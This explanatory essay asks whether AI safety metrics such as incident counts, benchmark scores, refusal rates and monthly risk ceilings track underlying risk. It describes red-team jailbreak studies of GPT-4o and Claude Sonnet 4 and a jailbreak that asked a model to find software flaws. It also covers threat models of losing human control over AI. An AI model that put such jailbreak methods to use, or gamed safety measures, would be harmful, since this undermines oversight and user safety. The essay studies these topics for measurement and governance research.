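# Whether headline safety metrics track underlying risk in AI governance

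## Reported safety figures and the risk they stand for

AI governance consists of the rules and institutions that governments, companies and standards bodies use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. A governance measure is any law, standard, company policy or agreement meant to reduce the risk from AI systems, such as the European Union's AI Act or a developer's own safety policy.

The public judges AI governance measures, and the AI systems they apply to, mostly by reported figures, called headline metrics. Underlying risk is the probability and severity of harm over a stated period, whether or not anyone measures it. A headline metric is useful to the extent that it changes with the underlying risk, but it can come to overstate or understate that risk.

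Most headline metrics for AI are benchmark scores, incident counts, ratings or audit results. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. United Nations University, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, describes one that tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Across 26 leading models, the rate of hallucination (false statements given as fact) ranged from 22% to 94%. The framing of the questions made a large difference. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reportedly scored 98.2% when the test presented a false claim as someone else's belief, and 64.4% when it presented the claim as the user's own.

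Journalists and researchers most often quote incident figures from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that contributors compile largely from news reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the same index. The chapter also notes that nearly all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but few do so for tests of responsible behaviour.

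Ratings place a company or a system on a scale. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 to 40, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. A company that discloses little may still run a safe system. Other ratings classify risk itself. The EU AI Act, for instance, sorts systems into categories such as prohibited practices and high-risk systems. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that regulators need such categories but warns against treating them as complete knowledge of the danger.

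An audit result is an outside examiner's conclusion about a company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching one of four assurance levels to each conclusion about the developers of the most capable models. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Two audits with the same favourable verdict could therefore deserve very different degrees of trust.

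### What goes into an incident count

An incident reaches a database only if people were using a system, the use did harm, and somebody reported it. The count is therefore a product:

**reported incidents = harm per unit of exposure × exposure × share of harms reported**

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both identify three factors that a raw incident count combines: exposure, the rate of harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harms that are reported. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven or tasks run. Multiplying exposure by the rate of harm gives the number of harms that took place, while the share reported affects only how many of them the public hears about.

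The number of incidents rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. Assuming the share of harms reported stayed constant, harm per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled over the year, but rose by about 29% if use grew by only a fifth. The database has no figures on use, so it cannot be used to determine which is closer to the truth. Abraham and colleagues write that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how widespread the systems are and how often people report what goes wrong.

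Incident counts also depend on who is counting. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 a month over the preceding period, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is roughly ten times the pace of the AI Incident Database. Both draw on news reports about the same world, so the gap must come from what each one collects and how it counts.

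The identity also leaves out severity. Ten mistaken refunds and ten deaths add the same amount to a count, so a year with fewer but more serious harms would look like an improvement.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Yearly counts are of little help with harms that are very rare and very grave, since the count will usually be zero. The more useful quantity for these is the hazard: the chance per month that a harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The hazard summed over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the harm occurs at some point in the period is

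**P = 1 − e^(−H)**

where e is the constant 2.718. With a hazard of 1% a month for 12 months, H is 0.12 and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The answer is a little under 12% because each month's 1% applies only if the earlier months have passed without harm. (Compounding month by month, 1 − 0.99^12, gives 11.4% instead of 11.3%. The formula treats the hazard as acting continuously.) If the same 1% a month persists for ten years, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70%.

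The probability that the harm has happened by the end of a period depends only on H, the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 2% a month for six months followed by six months of zero gives H = 0.12 and an 11% probability of harm over the year, and so does the reverse order. After six months, however, the probability is 11% in the first case and zero in the second, so an official who reviewed the second case then would find a perfect record.

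The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. A year without harm has a probability of 89% if the hazard is 1% a month and 79% if it is 2%, so such a year gives barely any reason to favor the lower figure.

### The missing comparison

The claim that a governance measure worked is a causal one. The measure's effect is the difference between the actual risk and what the risk would have been over the same period without the measure. Nobody can observe that hypothetical risk, so a before-and-after graph uses the risk from an earlier period in its place. This is a good substitute only if nothing else that affects the risk has changed.

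Other things have usually changed at the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the social psychologist Donald Campbell pointed out that historical changes that would have happened anyway, and many other projects, might move the same indicators as a public programme. Both problems are acute in AI, where the systems, their users and the rules can all change within a year.

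A hypothetical case shows how much a single graph can leave out. A regulator oversees companies whose AI agents make payments for customers, and the harm is a payment to a fraudster. In year one the agents make 10 million payments, of which 20 per million go to fraudsters. The companies report half of these, so the regulator publishes a count of 100. A new law then requires the companies to install a safeguard, and in year two the count falls to 60, a drop with at least five possible explanations.

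The first is real reduction: the safeguard stops 8 of every 20 fraudulent payments for good.

An improvement in a reported safety figure may mean that harm has only been postponed, with no fall in its total probability. For example, a safeguard might hold 80 fraudulent payments in a queue, which the companies using it then release unexamined in year three.

Gaming means improving the metric without reducing the risk it stands for. In this version the companies relabel many losses as customer error, and the share they report drops from 50% to 30%.

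Displacement is the movement of risk from a measured place, group or activity to an unmeasured one. The companies route 4 million payments through foreign subsidiaries outside the regulator's reach, where fraud continues at the old rate.

Lastly, something unconnected with the law may have changed. Here, exposure falls because a recession cuts the number of payments from 10 million to 6 million.

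| Explanation | Payments the regulator covers (millions) | Frauds per million | Share reported | Published count | All frauds in year two | Frauds the law prevented for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | 10 | 12 | 50% | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| Postponement | 10 | 12 | 50% | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Gaming | 10 | 20 | 30% | 60 | 200 | 0 |
| Displacement | 6 | 20 | 50% | 60 | 200 | 0 |
| Lower exposure | 6 | 20 | 50% | 60 | 120 | 0 |

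The published graph is identical in every row. A measurement that the regulated companies neither produce nor control would help distinguish some of the rows. A survey of bank customers that included clients of the foreign subsidiaries would find about 200 frauds under gaming and under displacement, so the regulator would know that the fall was spurious. The same survey would find 120 frauds in each of the remaining cases. The regulator could then identify the recession from payment volumes, but could detect the postponement in year two only by checking the queue.

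A change in exposure is an alternative explanation only if it would have happened without the law. In the recession row, if the law had caused customers to stop using the agents, the 80 fewer frauds would count as its effect, though people would also have lost whatever benefit they got from the 4 million payments.

Real cases are also likely to combine a change in fraud with a change in reporting. If the fraud rate fell to 16 per million and the share reported fell to 37.5%, the count would again be 60. The graph would show a drop of two fifths, although the law had cut fraud by only one fifth.

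### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of figures to become unreliable once people use them as targets. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person post on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart himself, quotes his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn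 Strathern in 1997.

The account describes the original remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis, so it is best read as a warning about a common pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that people have since used the term so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous. In the payments example, the regularity is that companies consistently report 50% of frauds. While that share holds, the reported count rises and falls with the harm. Once fines or reputations depend on the count, companies have a reason to change the share. The regulator may also have a motive to allow this. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success.

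Campbell had made a similar observation about social statistics. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. The second claim goes further than Goodhart's remark because it covers damage to the activity itself as well as to the number. In Chicago, officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and few with the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had decided little until recently. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

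*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) treats the two discoveries as independent, while Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably came first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference.

### Figures that overstate risk

A headline metric can also overstate risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that people report more incidents to the AI Incident Database when AI attracts more public attention, so the count can rise even if harm does not. Other counts can be inflated too, because notices to online platforms may include several complaints about one event, and a company that invests in detection will find more misuse than before.

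Some database entries record no injury. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Three described safety tests in which the testers had drawn out the harmful response themselves.

The AI Incident Database as a whole, however, probably undercounts incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of publicity, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of advanced AI, calls the yearly totals severe underestimates. Even if every total is too low, the totals can rise faster than the true number of incidents when reporting improves from one year to the next. If the invented regulator's law had cut fraud to 12 per million and also forced companies to report every case, the published count would have risen from 100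 to 120 in the year that fraud fell by 40%.

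## Whether safety benchmarks measure risk in the first place

A safety benchmark can fail to track risk even when no company games the score and no model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, because its questions may measure something other than danger. Such a benchmark has low validity, which is the degree to which a metric measures what people say it measures. In the payments example, every case in the published count was at least an actual fraud. A benchmark score may have no such direct link to harm, since a model that does well in a quiz about common misconceptions may still mislead its users.

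### Safety scores that rise with general capability

Researchers can detect one kind of invalidity by checking whether a safety score rises with models' general capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of language models and safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. For instance, a developer might train a larger model and advertise its higher truthfulness score without having worked on truthfulness.

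They started with the scores of 26 chat models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 12 benchmarks of general abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

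Next they reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and w the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

**C_i = (B · w)_i**

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

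Finally they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. Without ties, it is

**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety. Two models are one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means that the most capable model is the least safe, the next most capable the next least safe, and so on.

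The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They also repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet fine-tuned.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
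|---|---|---|---|
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Answering expert science questions, for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Reading problems chosen to fool earlier models | ANLI | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Avoiding group bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 14.1% |
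| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −92.5% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's training to refuse harmful requests.)

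Around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and a benchmark's subject was a poor predictor of whether it did. Most bias tests had low correlations, but one version of the BBQ bias test, in which the text supplies the answer, had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported this version as a safety metric, although BBQ's designers had included it only for comparison.

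The figures for WMDP are negative because the more capable models answered more questions about hazardous biology correctly, which lowered their safety scores. (Such knowledge is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm, which trials with human participants measure more directly.) A larger model could therefore improve on TruthfulQA and become more dangerous if misused, and a company that published only its TruthfulQA score would report the improvement but not the added risk.

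Even the choice of formula can turn a safety test into a capability test. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

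**Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)**

Only the first part of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that assigns 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is better because it is lower, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure built from the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation.

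### Objections to the correlation test

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between models. If ten models scored from 70.0% to 70.9% in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but the gain of 0.9 points would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. A safety technique that added ten points would stand out. The commenter nostalgebraist raised the point about small differences under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarised the study. The co-author adamk largely agreed, and added that a benchmark with little variation between models would usually, though not always, leave room for safety work to produce a visible improvement.

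This is a good reason to report the spread of scores alongside the correlation. But this defense does not apply to every benchmark. On ETHICS, scores correlated closely with capability and also rose steeply with it.

Another commenter, shash42, suggested that the correlation might reflect safety research, because newer models may be both more capable and the product of more safety research. In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations are not evidence of a causal link and that they may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques.

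The base models provide a partial check on this objection. Developers do most of their safety training after the base stage, so it can hardly explain why the correlations for TruthfulQA, ETHICS and GPQA were already about 70% to 80% in base models. The correlation for jailbreak resistance, however, was −79.2% among base models and only −31.4% among chat models, as one would expect if safety training had offset some of the effect of capability. The objection is therefore stronger for tests of behaviour under attack than for tests of knowledge.

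The sample is also small. Even if the 26 models were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in twenty, and eight of them came from the same family, Qwen. The low figures in the table are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, although those near 80% are not in doubt.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters for working out what caused the improvement. If a company adopts a truthfulness policy and its score then rises by ten points, it has to estimate how much the score would have risen with scale alone before attributing the gain to the policy. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

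The figures describe models available by mid-2024, nearly all with open weights, and the relationships change over time. According to adamk and colleagues, TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern. Work from 2026 has documented other reasons why a safety score can fail to measure risk.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

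*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks found through keyword searches of conference papers and preprints. It defines safety broadly, as the prevention of any harm from AI, so the collection includes tests of bias and privacy. Several authors coded the benchmarks by hand and checked one another's work.

A review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of failure. Five cover problems that researchers understand well but rarely treat as safety issues, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two can reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen. One lets several AI agents interact and has revealed herding among them.

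Fixed questions let researchers compare models on equal terms, but a model can pass all of them and still fail in a way the designers did not imagine. Only 34% of the benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks they cover.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail scoring. Like an incident count, a pass rate contains no information about severity. 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

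A pass rate is the share of a particular set of prompts that a model handled well, not the probability of harm in ordinary use. In 68% of the benchmarks, each test consists of one prompt and one reply, whereas real users often continue a conversation over many turns.

These percentages describe the collection and may not hold for all safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks once new ones no longer revealed new patterns. That rule is better for finding the different kinds of flaw than for estimating how common each one is. But a figure of 81% could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

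### From refusal rate to real-world harm

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Several steps separate this number from harm. Designers turn a broad idea of safety into scenarios and prompts, then score the model's replies. For harm to occur outside the test, someone must make such a request, the model must comply, the reply must be useful, and the person must act on it. Yu and colleagues call the score a proxy of a proxy and argue that validity weakens at each step.

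They showed how much one missing step can matter by adding how often people make each kind of request:

**exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries**

The refusal rates came from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. The shares came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculation gives these results:

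| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | 8 |
| Hate and toxicity | 86.0% | 0.14% | 20 |
| Violence and extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | 251 |
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | 2,058 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only three percentage points, but the model would comply with about eight times as many sexual requests as violent ones. These counts measure exposure rather than injury, and eight replies about self-harm could easily do more damage than 2,058 sexual ones. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as test prompts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat users may not be typical.

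In one case they followed the chain all the way to money, estimating what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiplied five numbers:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright jailbreaks, about 0.6%
- the share of real queries that resemble jailbreaks, about 1%
- the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit, about 0.2%
- the platform's queries per year, 3.65 million
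- a typical award of damages in a US copyright case, $31,591

The product is about $13,000 a year. Yu and colleagues got roughly $10,000 because they rounded the inputs to powers of ten. Only the first of the five numbers comes from the benchmark. Replacing the typical award with a low value from the same court data, $345, reduces the product to about $140, and using a high value, $2.9 million, raises it to about $1.2 million, while the benchmark score stays the same.

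The lawsuit figure is the weakest input. It is the number of US copyright suits divided by the number of takedown notices in a public database, and neither count is specific to chatbots. Yu and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and it should not be read as a forecast. In their calculation, halving the failure rate would halve the expected loss only if the other four numbers stayed the same.

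### Failed tests without harmful outcomes

A proxy can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 automated attempts to obtain harmful content from each of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They judged the replies by a technical criterion and a harm-based one.

For the technical criterion, an AI model from the other company scored how fully each reply engaged with the request, and a score of at least 0.6 out of 1 counted as a successful attack. GPT-4o failed 60.9% of the tests and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 40.0%. For the harm-based criterion, one author read every reply that the AI judge had counted as a success and looked for specific steps someone could follow to cause harm. GPT-4o gave such steps in 45.8% of the 225 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in none.

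The gap arose largely because the AI judge often scored replies on their form. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes produced a structured reply that looked like compliance but refused the substance of the request, and the judge marked it as a breach. The two technical rates also cannot be compared with each other, because each model had a different judge.

This kind of error can affect decisions. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without learning how different they were. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial manipulation but does not define how to measure this, so a regulator could adopt the technical rate.

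The 0% figure is uncertain because it depends on one annotator, who read replies only once. The annotator kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can calculate how often a second reader would have agreed. The annotator also did not read replies that the AI judge had scored below 0.6, some of which may have been harmful. Even if the annotator had read every reply and made no mistakes, finding no harmful replies in 225 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

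Riegler and colleagues therefore had three AI graders score the replies again, using a published rubric for harmfulness. Two graded every reply and rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's as harmful, against 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The third, an Anthropic model, rated 13.6% of GPT-4o's replies and 1.9% of Claude's as harmful, but its content filter blocked it from grading 51 replies, 41 of them from GPT-4o.

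Claude Sonnet 4 produced harmful content in 0% to 11.6% of cases, depending on the grader. Graders disagreed partly because the rubric gives credit for partial compliance and the human annotator did not. All the harm-based results are far below 40%, and GPT-4o did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on all of them. This is good evidence that the technical rate overstated the harm from Claude Sonnet 4, but the correct figure remains uncertain. Newer models have since replaced both systems, and Riegler and colleagues did not repeat the test on them.

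They also cite earlier research in which AI judges labelled replies as successful jailbreaks even after researchers had removed all the factual content and left only a malicious tone. Other research they cite found the reverse problem, where small models looked safe in simple tests but failed against tailored attacks. A technical success rate can therefore be too high or too low.

A score can also be accurate for a whole system but not for the model inside it. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues built a system around a small language model to search a program for nine security flaws they had planted. The full system found all nine. Without its hand-built components, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two. The team had refined the system against these same nine flaws, so the perfect score means little by itself, but the contrast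 still shows that a system's result may reveal very little about its model.

Even a harm-based score omits what a person could have done without the model. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak that involved asking a model to find and fix software flaws, and replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. In July it proposed a draft severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result. The principle is sound, although Anthropic has an interest in a scale that discounts jailbreaks of its own products.

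## When a measure postpones harm instead of preventing it

A figure can measure harm correctly and still mislead if it covers too short a period. In the payments example, the companies held fraudulent payments in a queue until year three, which delayed the harm itself. Late reports to an auditor or slow entry of incidents into a database can produce a similar graph, but they delay only the record of the harm.

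The difference between postponing harm and preventing it matters most for catastrophes that can happen only once. Proposals to limit these rely on estimates of risk, often stated per month. Slower development can reduce the monthly risk while leaving the total probability of catastrophe unchanged or raising it.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard accumulates every month a system of a given capability is in use. If an AI agent has a small, constant chance of causing a disaster each month, two years of use carry twice the cumulative hazard of one year. Step hazard comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It grows with how far capability advances, however long the advance takes.

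The distinction between state risks and step risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) illustrates it with asteroids and superintelligent AI. An asteroid impact is a state risk, because the probability that a large asteroid has hit the Earth grows with each year that passes. The creation of the first superintelligent AI would be a step risk, because the danger would spike around a single event.

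Suppose a company takes 18 months to advance from one level of capability to another, and the step hazard of the advance is 1.386. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.386), or 75%. If the company takes 36 months instead, the average monthly hazard halves, from 0.077 to 0.0385, but the step hazard is still 1.386, so the probability of catastrophe is still 75%.

Now add a state hazard of 0.01 a month. The slower path has twice as many months of it:

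| Path | Months | Step hazard | State hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, step hazard only | 18 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Half speed, step hazard only | 36 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Full speed, both hazards | 18 | 1.386 | 0.18 | 1.566 | 79% |
| Half speed, both hazards | 36 | 1.386 | 0.36 | 1.746 | 83% |
| Half speed, extra time halves the step hazard | 36 | 0.693 | 0.36 | 1.053 | 65% |

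In the last row, the company uses the extra time for safety research that makes each advance half as dangerous. The extra 18 months add 0.18 of state hazard, so the research only has to cut the step hazard by more than 0.18, or about 13%, for the delay to lower the total.

An official who compared the two step-only paths at month 18 would see a large improvement. If the hazard is spread evenly, the chance of catastrophe by that month is 50% on the slower path and 75% on the faster one. The gap closes by month 36, so whether a postponement looks like a success can depend on the follow-up period.

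### How speed affects the total

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied whether slower technological progress makes human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss, less likely. For state hazard, they added up the danger by level of technology instead of by date:

**H = sum over technology levels of (hazard at that level × time spent there)**

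Faster progress shortens the time a society spends at each level of technology. A society that spends 20 years at a level where the hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% a year accumulates a total hazard of 0.02, while one that passes through in ten years accumulates 0.01. Permanent stagnation is the worst case, because any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Faster progress helps only if later technology becomes safe enough for the total hazard to stay finite. One argument that this is plausible is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

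Speed affects step hazard differently. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, running it later does not change the risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call his "Russian roulette" model. Ten experiments with a 5% risk each leave a 60% chance of survival whether they take ten months or ten years. Cancelling the most dangerous experiments would raise that chance.

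These results are weak grounds for opposing a slowdown in AI specifically, because they assume that everything affecting risk speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety tools improve with the calendar. The hazard at time t is

**(1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)²**

where a higher k means faster technological progress. With k = 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. With k = 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. An AI slowdown resembles this example more closely if safety research continues at its usual pace.

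In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post on their work, adds the exception that faster growth increases the risk from experiments if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

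Slowing down could reduce the total risk if the monthly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, for instance because staff cannot supervise many experiments at once. If the hazard rose with the square of speed, halving the speed would cut the monthly step hazard to a quarter and double the number of months. The total step hazard in the illustration would fall from 1.386 to 0.693, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, without any additional safety research.

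### A model with a risk ceiling and a deadline

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that governments could cap the existential risk each leading AI company creates, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. It also estimated that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped advancing. A regulator who accepted both points might promise a cap on monthly risk and a deadline for finishing development.

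The economist Li Gan examined whether a regulator could keep both promises. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, with state and step hazard contributing equally. At any moment,

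**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)**

where S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and understanding their inner workings. Adding 0.693 to S halves the hazard at a given capability and speed. Companies divide their computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and doing safety research, so building up S faster means doing less of something else.

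In Gan's numerical scenario no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so safety research has to reduce it about 57-fold. The natural logarithm of that reduction is 4.05, the amount of S required. Even if the companies put all their computing power into safety research, S would grow by only 0.236 a month, so the minimum time is

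**4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months**

The deadline leaves 30 months, which is the 18 months needed at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. Whether that is enough depends on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured. If research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum research time would be about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, 30 months is too short. Even that threshold is optimistic, because a company that spent all 30 months on safety research would never build the final system.

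Gan also constructs a policy that works under certain conditions. For 12 months, companies use all their computing power for safety research, and then they follow their original development path a year late. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and they use the rest for safety research.

This policy meets both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. The gap would be wider if both figures used the lower productivity, because full-speed development would then be more dangerous. Customers would receive no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

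Gan states that the inputs to the model are judgments, not estimates. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan cites other forecasters who put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting figure would not change the productivity requirements in his scenario, because he would scale the ceiling down with it.

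The assumed productivity of safety research is the more serious weakness. The AI Futures Project judged that outside review of companies' safety, with a government cap on risk, could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented this as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to give the same result, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes that delay reduces risk, so its 8% result cannot be evidence for that claim.

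The policy also relies on early safety knowledge remaining useful for much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability advanced, the policy would need more productive research than the scenario assumes.

### A monthly ceiling and the total risk

A low monthly risk can add up to a high total risk. A monthly hazard of 0.0492 gives a 4.8% probability of catastrophe in one month. Over 30 months, the cumulative hazard is 1.476, which gives a probability of 77.2%, slightly more than the 75% from full-speed development without a ceiling. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month per company would still allow a cumulative hazard of 0.9 for three companies over 30 months, which gives a 59% probability of catastrophe.

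These figures are upper limits. The policies in Gan's model carry much less risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. But someone who knew only that companies had complied with the ceiling could not rule out the higher figures.

The monthly figure is also a poor guide to later risk. On the full-speed path, hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and about three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. (Hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.) Companies on this path would meet the ceiling for the first 13 months without changing anything, and an annual review would find full compliance five or six months before the hazard peaks.

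Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total probability directly. To keep that probability below 10% over 30 months, for example, the monthly hazards would have to add up to less than 0.105, or an average of less than 0.0035 a month. A company could use up its budget in one dangerous month or spread it over many, but waiting would not renew it.

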